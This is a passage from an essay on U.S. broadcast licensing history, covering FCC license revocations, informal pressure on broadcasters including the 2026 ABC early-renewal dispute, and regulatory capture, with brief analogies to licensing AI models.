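Most of the others had abandoned their stations, failed to appear at their hearings or offered no evidence to support their applications. One, the Boston television station WHDH, lost to a rival applicant.

Even the eight cases about broadcasts seldom concerned program quality. Their subjects included rigged contests, misleading advertising and horse-racing information. Only KWK in St. Louis lost its license for broadcasts alone, and its offense was running fraudulent contests. Lawrence Lichty, a professor of communication at the University of Wisconsin, wrote in a 1973 essay in the BEA collection that no station had ever lost its license solely for breaking its programming promises. Stations have rarely lost their licenses over news coverage either. Even Suhr, who wants the FCC to consider distorted news at renewal, concedes in *Broadcast License Revocation Fact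 Check* that such cases are "still rare".

The official grounds for these decisions probably understate how much programming mattered. WDKD in Kingstree, South Carolina, had broadcast material that the FCC considered indecent, but the listed grounds also include an accusation that its owner misled the commission. A false statement is easier to prove than bad service, and punishing it raises fewer free-speech problems. WXUR, owned by a seminary headed by the radio preacher Carl McIntire, lost its license partly for violating the fairness doctrine and partly for misrepresenting its plans. The White House briefing book advised officials discussing the case to "emphasize misrepresentation aspect of case rather than fairness aspect".

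Even so, half the stations on the list were accused of something any owner could have known was wrong. An owner doesn't need a definition of the public interest to know that an application must be truthful. The vague standard gave the FCC its power over licenses, but it used that power mostly to punish people who had broken clear duties.

### Why the FCC seldom went that far

A broadcaster cannot operate without a license. GAO found that buyers paid far more for stations than the equipment was worth, because they were confident that the FCC would keep renewing the licenses. If the FCC refused to renew one, that extra value was lost at once. In the case of WOKO in Albany, New York, an appeals court said that only a "compelling" reason could justify leaving an owner with property worth only what a "sacrificial sale" would bring (opinion in NAB, 1946). WOKO had misled the FCC and still lost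 its license in 1947. The judges' reluctance is understandable, though, because the penalty was the same whether an owner had told one serious lie or many.

Taking away a license can also deprive listeners of a station. WXUR was the only broadcast station in Media, Pennsylvania, and one of the three judges who heard its appeal dissented because the fairness doctrine might have reduced the number of voices on the air. In Cheyenne, Wyoming, the FCC looked for an alternative to taking away KFBC's license. KFBC was the town's only television station, and its owner also had the only full-time AM station, the cable system and the newspaper. After the FCC banned joint ownership of cable systems and television stations, the owner offered to sell KFBC. The FCC ordered regular progress reports, and viewers kept the station.

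Removing a license also took years. The FCC revoked KWK's license in May 1963 but did not delete the station from its rolls until March 1966. WWIZ in Lorain, Ohio, lasted more than three years after the FCC decided against it. Stations' legal costs ranged from $100,000 to $1.5 million, according to press reports from 1975. The FCC's resources were also limited. In fiscal 1978, it had 399 staff positions for all its work on more than 9,000 broadcast stations.

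### Fines and short renewals

Congress gave the FCC the power to fine stations in 1960. Before then, the FCC had few penalties between a letter of reprimand and the loss of a license, apart from cease-and-desist orders, which it rarely issued. By the time Bittner wrote, fines ranged from a few hundred dollars for a badly calibrated meter to $10,000 for fraudulent billing. In the first decade, 87 percent of notices were for breaking a provision of the act or an FCC rule, often on matters such as logs and equipment tests. Lotteries, fraud and obscene language together accounted for 1.4 percent.

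The FCC could also renew a license for less than the full term, so that the station came up for review sooner. A study of 156 short renewals from the first decade of their use found that 72 percent were for one year. The main reasons were owners' failure to supervise their staff, repeated violations, and failure to keep promises made in the previous application. The FCC could therefore shorten a station's term for breaking a programming promise, though no station had lost its license for that alone.

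From fiscal 1975 through 1977, according to GAO, the FCC issued 360 fines and 36 short renewals, along with the 23 refusals and two revocations. That is about 14 fines for every license lost. About 5 percent of stations received a penalty of any kind in those three years.

### Deterrence or inaction

A low rate of license loss does not prove that the FCC was weak, because a threat that deters violations seldom has to be carried out. The rate depends on how many stations commit serious violations, how many of those the FCC catches, and how many of those it catches lose their licenses. If 0.3 percent of stations offend, and a formidable regulator catches them all and takes away half of their licenses, the loss rate is 0.15 percent. The rate is the same if 30 percent offend and a nearly useless regulator catches a tenth of them and takes away the licenses of one in twenty of those.

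Clay Whitehead, who directed the Office of Telecommunications Policy, told Congress in 1973 that the threat of nonrenewal affected stations throughout the license term. He was arguing for longer terms and so had a reason to overstate the fear, but his briefing book has examples that support him. When community groups threatened to challenge ABC's station in San Francisco, its manager and staff spent more than half their working time, and four or five nights a week, meeting with them. The station agreed to hire people and air programs, including an hour-long drama in Cantonese. In New York, Channel 11 became "a much more lively and alert operation" after a rival applied for its license, according to a *TV Guide* article reprinted in the book.

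These stations were responding to a current or imminent challenge, and few stations faced one. When GAO surveyed 527 station managers, only 24 reported an agreement with a citizens' group, and 14 of those said the agreement had probably or definitely been necessary to avoid or settle a petition. Owners may also have feared a hearing more than the loss of the license, since a hearing could cost them a great deal of money even if they won. Petitioners therefore had bargaining power as long as the FCC might order one.

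The threat of a penalty can also deter speech that the rules allow. In 1967 the FCC wrote into its rules that stations must notify people attacked on the air and let them reply. A station in Providence, Rhode Island, then asked McIntire to stop naming anyone in his programs, citing a possible $10,000 fine. Another in Lewisburg, Pennsylvania, dropped his program because it could not spare the staff time. Neither station had broken the rule, but both avoided controversy because complying was a burden, and listeners heard less argument as a result.

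The evidence of inaction is better where the FCC knew a station was doing poorly and renewed its license anyway. Commissioner Kenneth Cox thought every station should give at least 5 percent of its time to news, 1 percent to public affairs and 4 percent to other programs such as religion and education. Each renewal period, the staff sent him a list of the stations that fell short. He and Commissioner Nicholas Johnson dissented, but the majority renewed the licenses. In his dissent in *In Re Renewals of Broadcast Licenses for Arkansas, Louisiana and Mississippi*, Johnson (1973) wrote that he had objected throughout his term to the "automatic renewal" of substandard stations. Fear of losing a license had not prevented the poor service he complained about.

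Yet most commissioners had never adopted Cox's minimum, so the stations on his list had not broken a rule. The FCC could hardly deter owners from falling below a level it had not set. The low rate of license losses over programming therefore looks more like FCC inaction than deterrence, and the vagueness of the standard was part of the cause. Deterrence is more plausible for lying to the FCC, where the duty was clear and losses were most common, though nobody knows how many lies went undetected.

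Stations' experience raising money also suggests that the fear of losing a license was mild. Only about 17 percent of the managers in the GAO survey said the three-year license term seriously hurt their ability to raise money. If lenders had thought many licenses were at risk, more managers would probably have reported this problem.

Random audits would have given a clearer answer, because they detect violations whether or not anyone complains. GAO calculated that inspecting 385 randomly chosen commercial stations would be enough to estimate the compliance rate to within five percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. If nearly all the inspected stations had complied, the low rate of license loss would have been consistent with deterrence, though owners might have complied for other reasons.

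To find out whether the license threat caused the good behavior, researchers would need to see how stations behaved when the threat changed. Renewals were on a rolling schedule, so at any given time stations in some states were about to face renewal while similar stations elsewhere had almost three years to go. If stations aired more public-affairs programs as renewal approached and fewer afterwards, the threat probably had an effect, though a short-lived one. Renewals were opened to listeners in 1966, which also allowed a comparison between stations that faced active local groups and stations that did not.

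An agency that licensed AI models could gather such evidence from the start. It could test each model when the developer first applied and again before approval, then publish what the developer had fixed in between. If it published only the number of refusals, zero refusals could mean either that every developer had taken care or that the agency had approved whatever it received.

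## Informal pressure on license holders

The FCC can get stations to change what they do by hinting at trouble, without issuing a formal order, taking away a license, or even opening a formal case. Lawyers call this informal pressure "regulation by raised eyebrow". Officials have used it to influence programs they could not lawfully control, since section 326 of the Communications Act forbids the FCC to censor broadcasts.

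### Why a hint can be enough

Suppose a station is worth $500 million to its owner, and an official's remark raises the chance of losing the license from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. The owner will almost certainly keep the license, but the expected loss has risen by $4.5 million. If canceling one guest would remove the risk, many owners would cancel the guest.

The easiest way for a regulator to create such a risk is to make a public statement. In March 2026, FCC Chairman Brendan Carr accused broadcasters of distorting news about the war with Iran. He wrote that they had "a chance now to correct course before their license renewals come up", according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *FCC Chairman Brendan Carr targets news outlets* (2026). Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, pointed out that no licenses were due for renewal until 2028.

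Letters of inquiry, in which the FCC demands documents and written answers, burden a company more. By August 2026 ABC had responded to over 600 requests in two investigations and produced more than 13,000 pages, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). The agency can also leave a case open. Gomez said "the process is the punishment" about the investigation of a complaint that ABC's Philadelphia station had favored Kamala Harris in a presidential debate. FCC staff dismissed that complaint in January 2025. Carr became chairman four days later and soon reinstated it, and it was still pending 19 months afterwards.

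Delay puts especially strong pressure on a company that wants to buy or sell stations, because the FCC must approve the license transfers. In 2018 Tribune Media gave up its merger with Sinclair, another station owner, after the FCC ordered a hearing that might have lasted longer than the merger agreement. Companies that want quick approval have reason to offer concessions. In July 2025 the FCC approved Skydance's purchase of Paramount, the owner of CBS, after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS News. Courts seldom examine such promises, because the company best placed to sue has agreed to them.

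Vagueness makes all these methods more effective, because an owner who can't tell whether the station complies can't safely ignore an official's displeasure. A producer can't tell from official statements which jokes are safe. Carr has said that a broadcaster cannot run "a narrow, partisan circus" and still meet its obligations, but also that the FCC should not act as "a speech police". In a filing on the ABC licenses, Democratic congressman Raskin (2026) quoted the FCC's statement in its own manual that free expression best serves the public interest.

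TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that opposed the FCC's review of ABC, argued that the public interest standard is too vague to support even a small fine. If so, the vagueness weakens the FCC in court but helps it pressure stations informally, because a station that gives in to a hinted threat never gets a ruling on whether the FCC could have carried it out.

### The family viewing hour

In 1974 congressional committees told the FCC to report by the end of the year on what it was doing to protect children from violence and obscenity on television. Rules about violent programs would have raised free-speech problems, so Richard Wiley, the FCC's chairman, pressed the networks to regulate themselves. In an October speech he warned broadcasters that the government might have to act if they did not. In November he met the heads of ABC, CBS and NBC. The FCC's suggestions included keeping programs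 unsuitable for young children off the air until 9 p.m.

CBS took up the idea and the other networks followed, though the FCC never wrote a rule on it. In April 1975 the National Association of Broadcasters added a "family viewing" policy to its television code. From that September, stations that followed the code were to show only programs suitable for a general family audience in the first hour of network prime time and the hour before it (7 to 9 p.m. in most big eastern cities).

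The policy did not say which programs were suitable. CBS moved *All in the Family*, a hit comedy about a bigoted father and his liberal son-in-law, from 8 p.m. on Saturdays to 9 p.m. on Mondays. The show's producer, Norman Lear, and the unions representing Hollywood's writers, directors and actors sued.

Judge Warren Ferguson ruled for them in Los Angeles in November 1976. He found that Wiley had threatened the industry with government action and that the networks had adopted the policy because of that pressure. In Ferguson's view, the FCC could offer broadcasters suggestions but could not back its suggestions with threats.

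In 1979 an appeals court threw out the ruling, holding that the FCC should have considered the complaint first. The agency therefore had to judge the conduct of Wiley, its own former chairman. In 1983, nine years after his speech, it found that he had done nothing unlawful. By then the broadcasters' association had given up its code.

Wiley's aim was easier to defend than most, because many people would agree that protecting children serves the public interest. But he got the whole industry to change its programming within months, without a vote on a rule or a license hearing. The people who made the programs never got a lasting decision on whether his methods were legal.

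### Persuasion and coercion

The leading case on this kind of pressure concerned paperback books in Rhode Island, where the state had created a commission to protect young people from unsuitable reading. The commission could not ban books or prosecute anyone, but it sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, asked for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer would then visit to ask what they had done about the listed titles. The distributor of Bantam Books for most of the state stopped filling orders for those titles and pulled copies from shops.

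In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a state's notices to a book distributor were unconstitutional censorship. The state argued that the distributor had been free to ignore the notices. The Court replied that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The publishers sued, not the distributor. A distributor with hundreds of titles has little reason to risk prosecution for any one of them, so officials who want to suppress speech may find it easier to pressure an intermediary than the speaker.

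The Court applied the same principle to a regulator in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that oversees insurers and banks. According to the NRA, she privately told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would be less interested in pursuing its legal violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The justices unanimously held that the NRA could pursue its claim. Officials may criticize a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not threaten government punishment to suppress its views. Judges distinguish persuasion from coercion by considering the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient understood the message as a threat, and whether it mentioned adverse consequences.

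Some of the insurance at issue in *Vullo* had broken New York law, but the Court held that this did not decide the case, because a regulator with good grounds for an investigation can still use it to punish speech. In 2025 an appeals court nevertheless ruled that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018. Officials may therefore owe no damages even when a court finds that they unlawfully punished speech.

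### ABC and the FCC

In September 2025 Jimmy Kimmel, who hosts ABC's late-night comedy show, criticized how President Trump and his supporters had reacted to the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Carr responded on a podcast, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." He said that either the companies would "take action" on Kimmel or the FCC would have more work to do. According to a fuller transcript from FIRE, a free-speech group, Carr also said it was time for local stations to tell Disney, ABC's parent, that they would stop showing Kimmel because they risked "fines or license revocations".

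The pressure fell on intermediaries, as in *Bantam Books*, because the local stations that hold the licenses do not write Kimmel's jokes. Nexstar, which owned many ABC affiliates and needed the FCC's approval to buy a rival, Tegna, said within hours that it would drop the show. ABC suspended Kimmel the same day and brought him back about a week later. The timing suggests that Carr's remarks mattered, but ABC describes the suspension in its complaint as its own editorial judgment.

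On April 23, 2026, two days before the White House Correspondents' Dinner, Kimmel joked that the First Lady had the glow of "an expectant widow". A gunman then attacked the dinner. On April 27 Trump demanded that ABC fire Kimmel, and on April 28 the FCC ordered all eight stations that ABC owns to apply for license renewal within 30 days. The licenses were due to expire between December 2028 and August 2031. Carr estimated that the FCC had not ordered early renewals for 50 or 60 years, apart from an order the day before to a smaller company, Bridge News.

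The stations filed on May 28, under protest. New York's WABC objected that the FCC had "never articulated" the hiring standard the station had allegedly broken, Audacy reported. On the same day, the FCC issued a general reminder of broadcasters' public-interest duties, including those on distorted news, hoaxes, indecency and airtime for candidates. The agency later cited this notice as evidence that it held every broadcaster to the same obligations.

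The review soon extended beyond hiring. On July 16, ABC chose to stream a prime-time speech by Trump instead of broadcasting it live. During the speech, Trump said that ABC and NBC should lose their licenses for not covering it. Six days later, Carr said the FCC would consider ABC's decision as part of the license review. The April order allowed this because it cited ABC's "public interest obligations more broadly" as well as the hiring investigation, whereas a review limited to hiring rules could not have covered a programming decision.

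ABC, Disney and the stations sued the FCC on August 18. By then more than 150,000 people had commented on the renewals, most of them in support of the stations.

### Two explanations for the early review

The FCC's explanation is that Disney had been uncooperative. In the FCC's *Defendants’ Combined Motion to Dismiss* (2026), government lawyers pointed out that the agency began investigating Disney's diversity policies in March 2025, months before Carr's remarks about Kimmel, over reports of racial quotas for writers and crew and of bonuses tied to diversity goals. Disney's latest answers arrived on April 21, 2026, and FCC staff found them badly deficient. A long-standing rule lets the FCC call for an early renewal application whenever it considers one "essential to the proper conduct of a hearing or investigation". The lawyers argued that a renewal proceeding would give the agency broader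 access to information. They added that Carr had discussed early renewals in March, weeks before Trump's demand.

ABC says the FCC was punishing it for what it broadcast and used the hiring investigation as a pretext. Trump had been calling for ABC to lose its license since at least September 2024, before the investigation began. ABC also argued that the review could only hurt it. Under section 307(d) of the Communications Act, the FCC may not grant a renewal more than 30 days before the old license expires, but nothing stops it from refusing one earlier. The Philadelphia station might have had to wait until July 2031 for a favorable answer.

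The FCC's chronology shows that Kimmel did not cause the hiring investigation. It explains much less about why the agency turned to a tool it had barely used in half a century just one day after the president demanded Kimmel's firing. On May 15, more than two weeks after the order, FCC staff sent Disney their detailed account of what was wrong with its answers. Carr's remarks in March are also weak support, because he made them within days of threatening stations' licenses over their coverage of Iran. They suggest that the idea came before the joke about the First Lady, but not that it was unrelated to speech.

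Discussing the early renewals with the *Financial Times*, Carr said, "If you didn't take us seriously, now you should." ABC calls the remark a threat over its programs, while the FCC says Carr was talking about the hiring investigation. Even if the FCC is right, its chairman was describing a license review as a way to make a company more compliant.

### What the judge decided

Judge Loren AliKhan of the federal district court in Washington heard the case on October 6. She asked the FCC to list its other tools for obtaining the documents, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*. If an ordinary subpoena would have worked, the agency had less reason to put eight licenses at risk. In reply to the FCC's list, ABC argued that the agency had in effect admitted that the hiring investigation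 could not justify early renewal, Law360's *FCC Using 'Excuses' To Threaten Licenses, ABC Says* reported.

To win a retaliation claim, ABC had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the FCC's action would deter a person "of ordinary firmness" from speaking again, and that the speech had caused the action. The FCC disputed the last two points. It argued that a company with $94 billion in annual revenue would not be easily deterred, and that the stations could stay on the air during the review and any appeal.

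On November 25, AliKhan granted a preliminary injunction that stopped the early review. She also refused to dismiss the lawsuit, although the FCC had argued that Congress gave such disputes to the appeals courts. "This is not a close case," she wrote. She found that ABC was likely to prove retaliation, including the link between its speech and the review. The ruling is not a final judgment that the FCC broke the law.

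Judge AliKhan's reasoning on deterrence matters most for licensing in general. She found that the early proceedings alone created "a risk sufficient to chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness" because the possible penalty was "extreme, indeed existential" (quoted in Inquisitr, *Judge Loren AliKhan bars FCC from early review of ABC licenses*, 2026). The stations could sue without first losing their licenses or even going to a hearing. An owner who drops an interview while the threat is pending cannot recover it by winning the case years later.

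AliKhan refused ABC's broader request for an order against "any actions, formal or informal" meant to coerce its editorial decisions. Kunzelman and Bedayn report in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC* that ABC had not specified what threats it expected beyond the renewal proceedings. Judges can stop an existing formal proceeding much more easily than a future remark. AliKhan's order therefore leaves Carr free to criticize ABC's programs, and ABC would have to return to court if it thought he had made another threat.

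An FCC spokesperson called the part of the ruling that favored ABC "wrong on the facts and wrong on the law" and said the agency expected to win in the end. As of December 5, Freedom of the Press Foundation's running account of the dispute listed no appeal.

Gomez said the ruling showed that the FCC was "a paper tiger whose threats crumble when challenged" (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). This threat did crumble, but few license holders can afford the lawyers Disney can. ABC cites an Associated Press account of KCBS, a California radio station that the FCC investigated over its reports on immigration agents. The station demoted a popular anchor and cut back on political programs.

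### What the pressure changed

ABC also yielded to pressure, even as it prepared to fight the FCC. In February 2026 the FCC questioned whether ABC's talk show *The View* had followed the equal-opportunities rule when it interviewed James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas. The rule requires a station that gives airtime to one candidate to offer the same to rival candidates, though news interviews are exempt. As of August, no candidate had appeared on the program since the inquiry began. ABC said it had passed over several possible guests and left out clips it would otherwise have shown. It also said it would not ordinarily have streamed Trump's July speech.

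The FCC called any such effects minimal and "self-inflicted". ABC had a reason to emphasize them, because proof of chilled speech helped its case. But anyone can check whether candidates appeared on *The View*, and a six-month gap in their appearances during an election year is hard to dismiss.

None of these changes made hiring at ABC fairer, which was the official purpose of the early review. They also did not help voters compare candidates. A program that invites no candidates complies with the equal-opportunities rule, but its viewers learn less. The threat to ABC's licenses was strong enough to change what a national network broadcast, but the changes did little for any goal that Congress had given the FCC. The public-interest standard helped officials connect a hiring dispute, a comedian's jokes and a decision about a presidential speech to the same eight licenses, but it did not specify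 which of these should matter.

More precise duties would have helped ABC only in part. FCC staff ruled in 2002 that *The View* qualified for the news-interview exemption, and ABC relied on that ruling for more than 20 years. In March 2026 the FCC ordered ABC's Houston station to request a new ruling. The early-renewal rule also let the FCC decide when an application was "essential". Officials who can reopen settled questions and choose when to review a license can pressure a company even where its duties are clear. An agency that licensed AI models could do the same to their developers.

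## Industry capture of broadcast licensing

Broadcasters had influence over the FCC even though it could put pressure on them. Regulation is captured when the regulated industry's influence makes it consistently serve that industry at the public's expense. Critics suspected capture in radio even before the 1927 act passed. In 1926 Morris Ernst of the American Civil Liberties Union wrote that the proposed law referred to the "public interest" but would operate "for private profit".

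### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set three conditions for a claim of capture. Whoever makes the claim should define the public interest in terms that evidence could prove wrong, and show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Showing that the industry gained isn't enough, because companies can also profit from a mistake or from a rule that serves the public well.

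The way writers have used an 1892 letter shows how easily people skip the last two steps. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to try to have the Interstate Commerce Commission abolished, because he expected the commission to come to share "the business and railroad view of things". As Carpenter and Moss point out, the letter proves only what Olney expected, yet writers have cited it ever since as proof that the railroads captured their regulator.

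They also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Suppose licensing would be worth $100 million a year to the public if no company interfered with it. If industry influence costs the public $30 million a year, capture is weak and the public is still better off with licensing. If it costs $130 million, capture is strong, and the public would be better off with no licensing or a completely new system. Many writers recommend abolishing licensing once they find some capture, but that makes sense only when capture is strong.

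### Coase and Stigler

Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that the government did not need to choose broadcasters. Moss and Fein (2003) summarize his reasoning in *Radio Regulation Revisited*. Almost every resource is scarce, and two people cannot use the same field at once for wheat and for parking. The law deals with this by giving somebody an exclusive right to the field, and that right can be sold. Coase thought frequencies could work the same way. The government would define the rights and auction them, and buyers could resell them to whoever valued them most. To prevent interference, Congress only had to settle where each right began and ended, not who deserved one.

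Coase believed that Congress had made an honest mistake. But by giving licenses away, Congress gave applicants a reason to fight over them. Hazlett (1990), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, put the value of free television licenses at about $858 million for 1975 alone, in 1985 dollars. Applicants could not bid in cash, so they competed by using lawyers and political friends and by making promises about programs.

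In 1971 George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that as a rule an industry acquires regulation and has it "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". This happens because companies have more reason to organize than consumers do. Suppose that each year a rule costs 10 million households $2 each and brings ten stations $2 million each. Every station has reason to hire a lobbyist, but a household has little reason to fight over $2. Stigler thought industries wanted subsidies, barriers to new competitors and limits on substitutes, such as the limits butter makers want on margarine.

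His standard of proof was much looser than the one Carpenter and Moss propose. He wrote that a law's "truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". But every regulation leaves somebody richer, so a researcher who reasons this way will find capture in all of them.

### Who wanted the 1927 act

Hazlett applied a version of Stigler's theory to the origins of radio licensing. He argued that the large broadcasters wanted federal control because it would keep newcomers out. In 1925 the National Association of Broadcasters asked for a licensing test based on the public's needs, with "due consideration" for existing stations. That year's national radio conference voted down a proposal to widen the broadcast band by 50 percent.

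In the autumn of 1926, the *Chicago Tribune*'s station WGN sued a rival that had moved too close to its frequency. The judge in the case, *Oak Leaves*, ruled in November that WGN had gained a right to the frequency by using it first. If other courts had followed this ruling, stations could have stopped interference by suing each other, as neighbors do over land. Hazlett argues that the ruling alarmed Congress, because owners with a property right would owe politicians nothing. In December Congress made stations sign away any claim to own their frequencies, and in February it passed the Radio Act. The big stations kept their frequencies free of charge and gained protection from competitors, while politicians gained influence over the stations.

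One weak point in Hazlett's account is the timing. Twight's *What congressmen knew and when they knew it* argues that the claim that *Oak Leaves* caused Congress to act rests on an inaccurate chronology. The House had passed a radio bill in March 1926 and the Senate its own in July, months before the ruling. The case may have hurried the final compromise, but most of Congress had already voted for licensing.

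The other weak point is motive. Moss and Fein find that lawmakers worried constantly about a few companies controlling a medium with great political influence. Herbert Hoover told Congress in 1924 that it was "inconceivable" that the public would let any one group control radio. An auction would have stopped interference but let the richest bidders buy the frequencies. The worry about concentrated control explains why Congress treated radio differently from newspapers, which anyone with a press could start. It explains the commission's later decisions less well, because they helped the commercial networks dominate radio.

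The standard example of capture is the new Federal Radio Commission's refusal, in April 1927, to widen the broadcast band. The commission said that listeners would suffer "manifest inconvenience" because they would need new sets. Hazlett calls this argument plainly false. Listeners with old sets would still have received the old band, with fewer stations crowded onto it. Instead of widening the band, the commission reduced crowding by dropping stations, and in July it did not renew the licenses of 83 stations.

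He is right that the argument was bad, but that doesn't show who was behind the decision. Moss and Lackow (2008), in *Rethinking the Role of History in Law & Economics*, searched the record for evidence against capture. They found that every major interest group publicly opposed widening the band in 1927, and that broadcasters themselves disagreed about it at the commission's hearings. According to ProMarket, an online magazine about economics and politics, radio manufacturers had their own reason to favor a fixed band, because new wavelengths could have made their receivers obsolete. The commission might well have refused to widen the band even if the broadcasters had said nothing.

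### How educational stations lost their frequencies

The treatment of colleges is stronger evidence of capture. By the end of 1924, the Commerce Department had licensed 151 colleges and universities. The Federal Radio Commission then judged stations by their equipment, finances, staff and ability to broadcast continuously, and commercial stations did better on all four. When the commission reallocated frequencies in 1927 and 1928, it made nearly every educational station share its frequency with others. A college that could broadcast for only part of the day had trouble building an audience or justifying the expense. The number of educational stations fell from 98 in 1927 to 43 in 1933, or from about 13 percent of all stations to 7 percent. Network affiliates received 21 of the 24 clear channels, which were frequencies largely free of interference over a wide area.

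The industry had asked for something close to this. In the early 1920s David Sarnoff of the Radio Corporation of America, which later created NBC, argued that the "well-organized station" deserved the most protection. The *Harvard Business Review* concluded in 1935 that the commission "actually chose to further the ends of the commercial broadcasters".

But the commissioners may have thought that a station with a strong signal and popular programs served more people. Media historian Allison Perlman describes their reasoning this way in Broadband Breakfast's *From the Beginning, Politics Triggered Broadcasting*. By that logic, stations that sold advertising and sought large audiences served the public best. The act did not specify whether the public interest meant pleasing the most listeners or also included the listeners whom commercial stations neglect. The commission did its job under the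 first reading, but under the second it departed from the public interest and the industry profited.

### Protecting broadcasters from cable

Broadcasters wanted to suppress competition from cable television, just as Stigler's butter makers wanted to suppress margarine. Hazlett writes that for nearly its whole existence the FCC had openly restricted competition with broadcasters, "particularly cable television". Early cable systems brought local signals to homes with poor reception. They became a threat to broadcasters when they began to import programs from distant cities by microwave relay.

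In 1962 the FCC refused to let a company called Carter Mountain relay additional distant signals to cable systems in Wyoming, because the competition might have put a local station out of business. An appeals court upheld the refusal the next year. In 1966 the FCC barred cable systems in the country's 100 largest television markets from importing distant stations unless they showed at a hearing that this would serve the public interest. The FCC kept its limits on distant signals until 1980.

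The Wyoming decision had a respectable reason. Cable companies wired towns but not remote ranches, so people outside the towns would have lost their local television if the station had closed. That reason was much weaker in New York or Los Angeles, where viewers already had several stations. In the large markets, the FCC was concerned about new stations on the UHF band, which had weak signals and few viewers. But the rule also protected profitable existing stations, and viewers went without channels that cable companies were ready to sell them.

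### Richard Mack and Channel 10

In the 1950s companies also tried to influence who the FCC licensed. Four applicants wanted Channel 10 in Miami. After a comparative hearing, the examiner recommended WKAT, a radio station with strong local ties. But in February 1957 four of the seven commissioners, including Richard Mack, voted to give the license to a subsidiary of National Airlines.

A year later, Mack had to explain himself to a House subcommittee. Since joining the FCC in 1955, he had borrowed at least $2,650 from Thurman Whiteside, a Miami lawyer and childhood friend, Time reported. Whiteside admitted favoring the airline and talking to Mack about the case. He had also given Mack a one-sixth share in an insurance agency, which later sold the airline's television subsidiary a policy with a $20,000 premium. Mack had made nearly $10,000 from the agency by the end of 1956. He denied that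 any of this had affected his vote and said the airline would have won without him. He told a member of the subcommittee that it had not occurred to him that accepting the money was improper. Mack resigned. Government investigators found that he had received $35,000 in salary and $41,000 from outside sources in two years, according to a later report in Time.

Losing applicants had also tried to influence the decision improperly. The owner of WKAT had personally visited Mack and enlisted politicians and other acquaintances to speak to him. In 1960 the FCC disqualified WKAT, the airline's subsidiary and a third applicant because "each of them sought to influence the results by factors unrelated to the merits", as quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *WKAT, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1961). The license went by default to the only remaining applicant. The airline's subsidiary later appealed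 in *Public Service Television Inc v. Federal Communications Commission*, and the court again let its disqualification stand.

Prosecutors failed to convict anyone. In 1959 one juror held out against convicting Mack and Whiteside. The government later dropped the charges against Mack, who was seriously ill, and a second jury acquitted Whiteside.

Similar cases arose outside Miami. In 1962 FCC examiners ruled that a 1956 television award in Jacksonville was void because Mack had privately discussed the applicants' merits, according to *Jacksonville Broadcasting Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*. Broadcasting Telecasting (1958) reported that George McConnaughey, a former FCC chairman, told the House subcommittee he had met privately with applicants for Channel 5 in Boston. The subcommittee's chief counsel found evidence of private contacts in almost every major television case.

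These scandals are better evidence of corruption than of capture. The applicants were competing against each other, and broadcasters as a group gained nothing when an airline won a license over a radio station. The cable rules are stronger evidence of capture because they protected the whole broadcast industry for years, although they caused no comparable scandal.

### Jobs and information

Companies can also influence regulators by hiring them. One of the losing Miami applicants paid a former FCC commissioner, Robert Jones, $2,000 to speak to a sitting commissioner. In 2011 Commissioner Meredith Baker left the FCC to work for Comcast, the cable company, four months after voting to approve its purchase of NBCUniversal. Carpenter and Moss use her move as an example of capture that is plausible but unproven. The FCC approved the purchase by four votes to one, so it would have gone through without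 her vote. It would be more worrying if commissioners who hoped for industry jobs went easy on companies for years beforehand. Researchers could look for this by comparing the votes of commissioners who later joined the industry with their colleagues' votes in the same cases.

Regulators also depend on companies for facts. In the 1970s, broadcasters warned that pay-cable channels would buy up films and sports events that had been free to watch. The FCC then limited which films and events cable systems could sell. In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), an appeals court struck down those limits, finding that the FCC had too little evidence that the danger was real. The broadcasters might have been right, but they stood to gain from the rules, and the FCC had acted on their prediction without properly testing it.

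### Explanations other than capture

Congress influenced some of the commission's decisions more than broadcasters did. The commission's first general counsel, Louis Caldwell, complained of "political pressure constantly exercised" in all kinds of cases. In 1932 a Brookings Institution study judged that probably no similar body had ever faced so much pressure from Congress. In 1928 Congress told the commission to divide licenses fairly among five regions, because southern members thought the South had too few stations. Under the resulting quota, two Chicago stations lost their frequencies to one in Indiana. Established broadcasters in New York and Chicago had much to lose from the quota, so they would hardly have chosen it if they had controlled the commission's policy.

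A lack of money can produce the same results as capture. Congress at first gave the Federal Radio Commission no funds, and Hoover paid its expenses from the Commerce Department's budget. An agency with few staff will tend to keep existing license holders because that takes less work than comparing them with newcomers. If the agency got more staff and still favored incumbents, the case for capture would be stronger.

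Sincere belief in local service is the hardest explanation to separate from capture, because it led the FCC to protect the stations that wanted protection. This belief explains the Wyoming decision well but the pay-cable limits less well, since popular films have little to do with local service. Of the broadcasting cases, the cable restrictions come closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's three conditions. Viewers had fewer choices, established stations benefited, and broadcasters had campaigned for the rules. Even so, this may have been weak capture, because the FCC also prevented interference between stations.

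### What the vague standard added

The FCC's written decision to give Channel 10 to the airline did not look suspicious. The commission praised the airline's plan for its owners to manage the station and rated the airline equal to WKAT in several other respects. The examiner had given more weight to local ties. Suppose one applicant scores nine for local ties and four for management, and another scores four and nine. Whoever sets the weight of each factor also decides who wins, and the public-interest standard let the commissioners set the weights afresh in each case. Investigators exposed Mack by looking at his finances, and could not have done so by reading the decision. In an auction, an official who gave the license to the second-highest bidder would have had to explain why.

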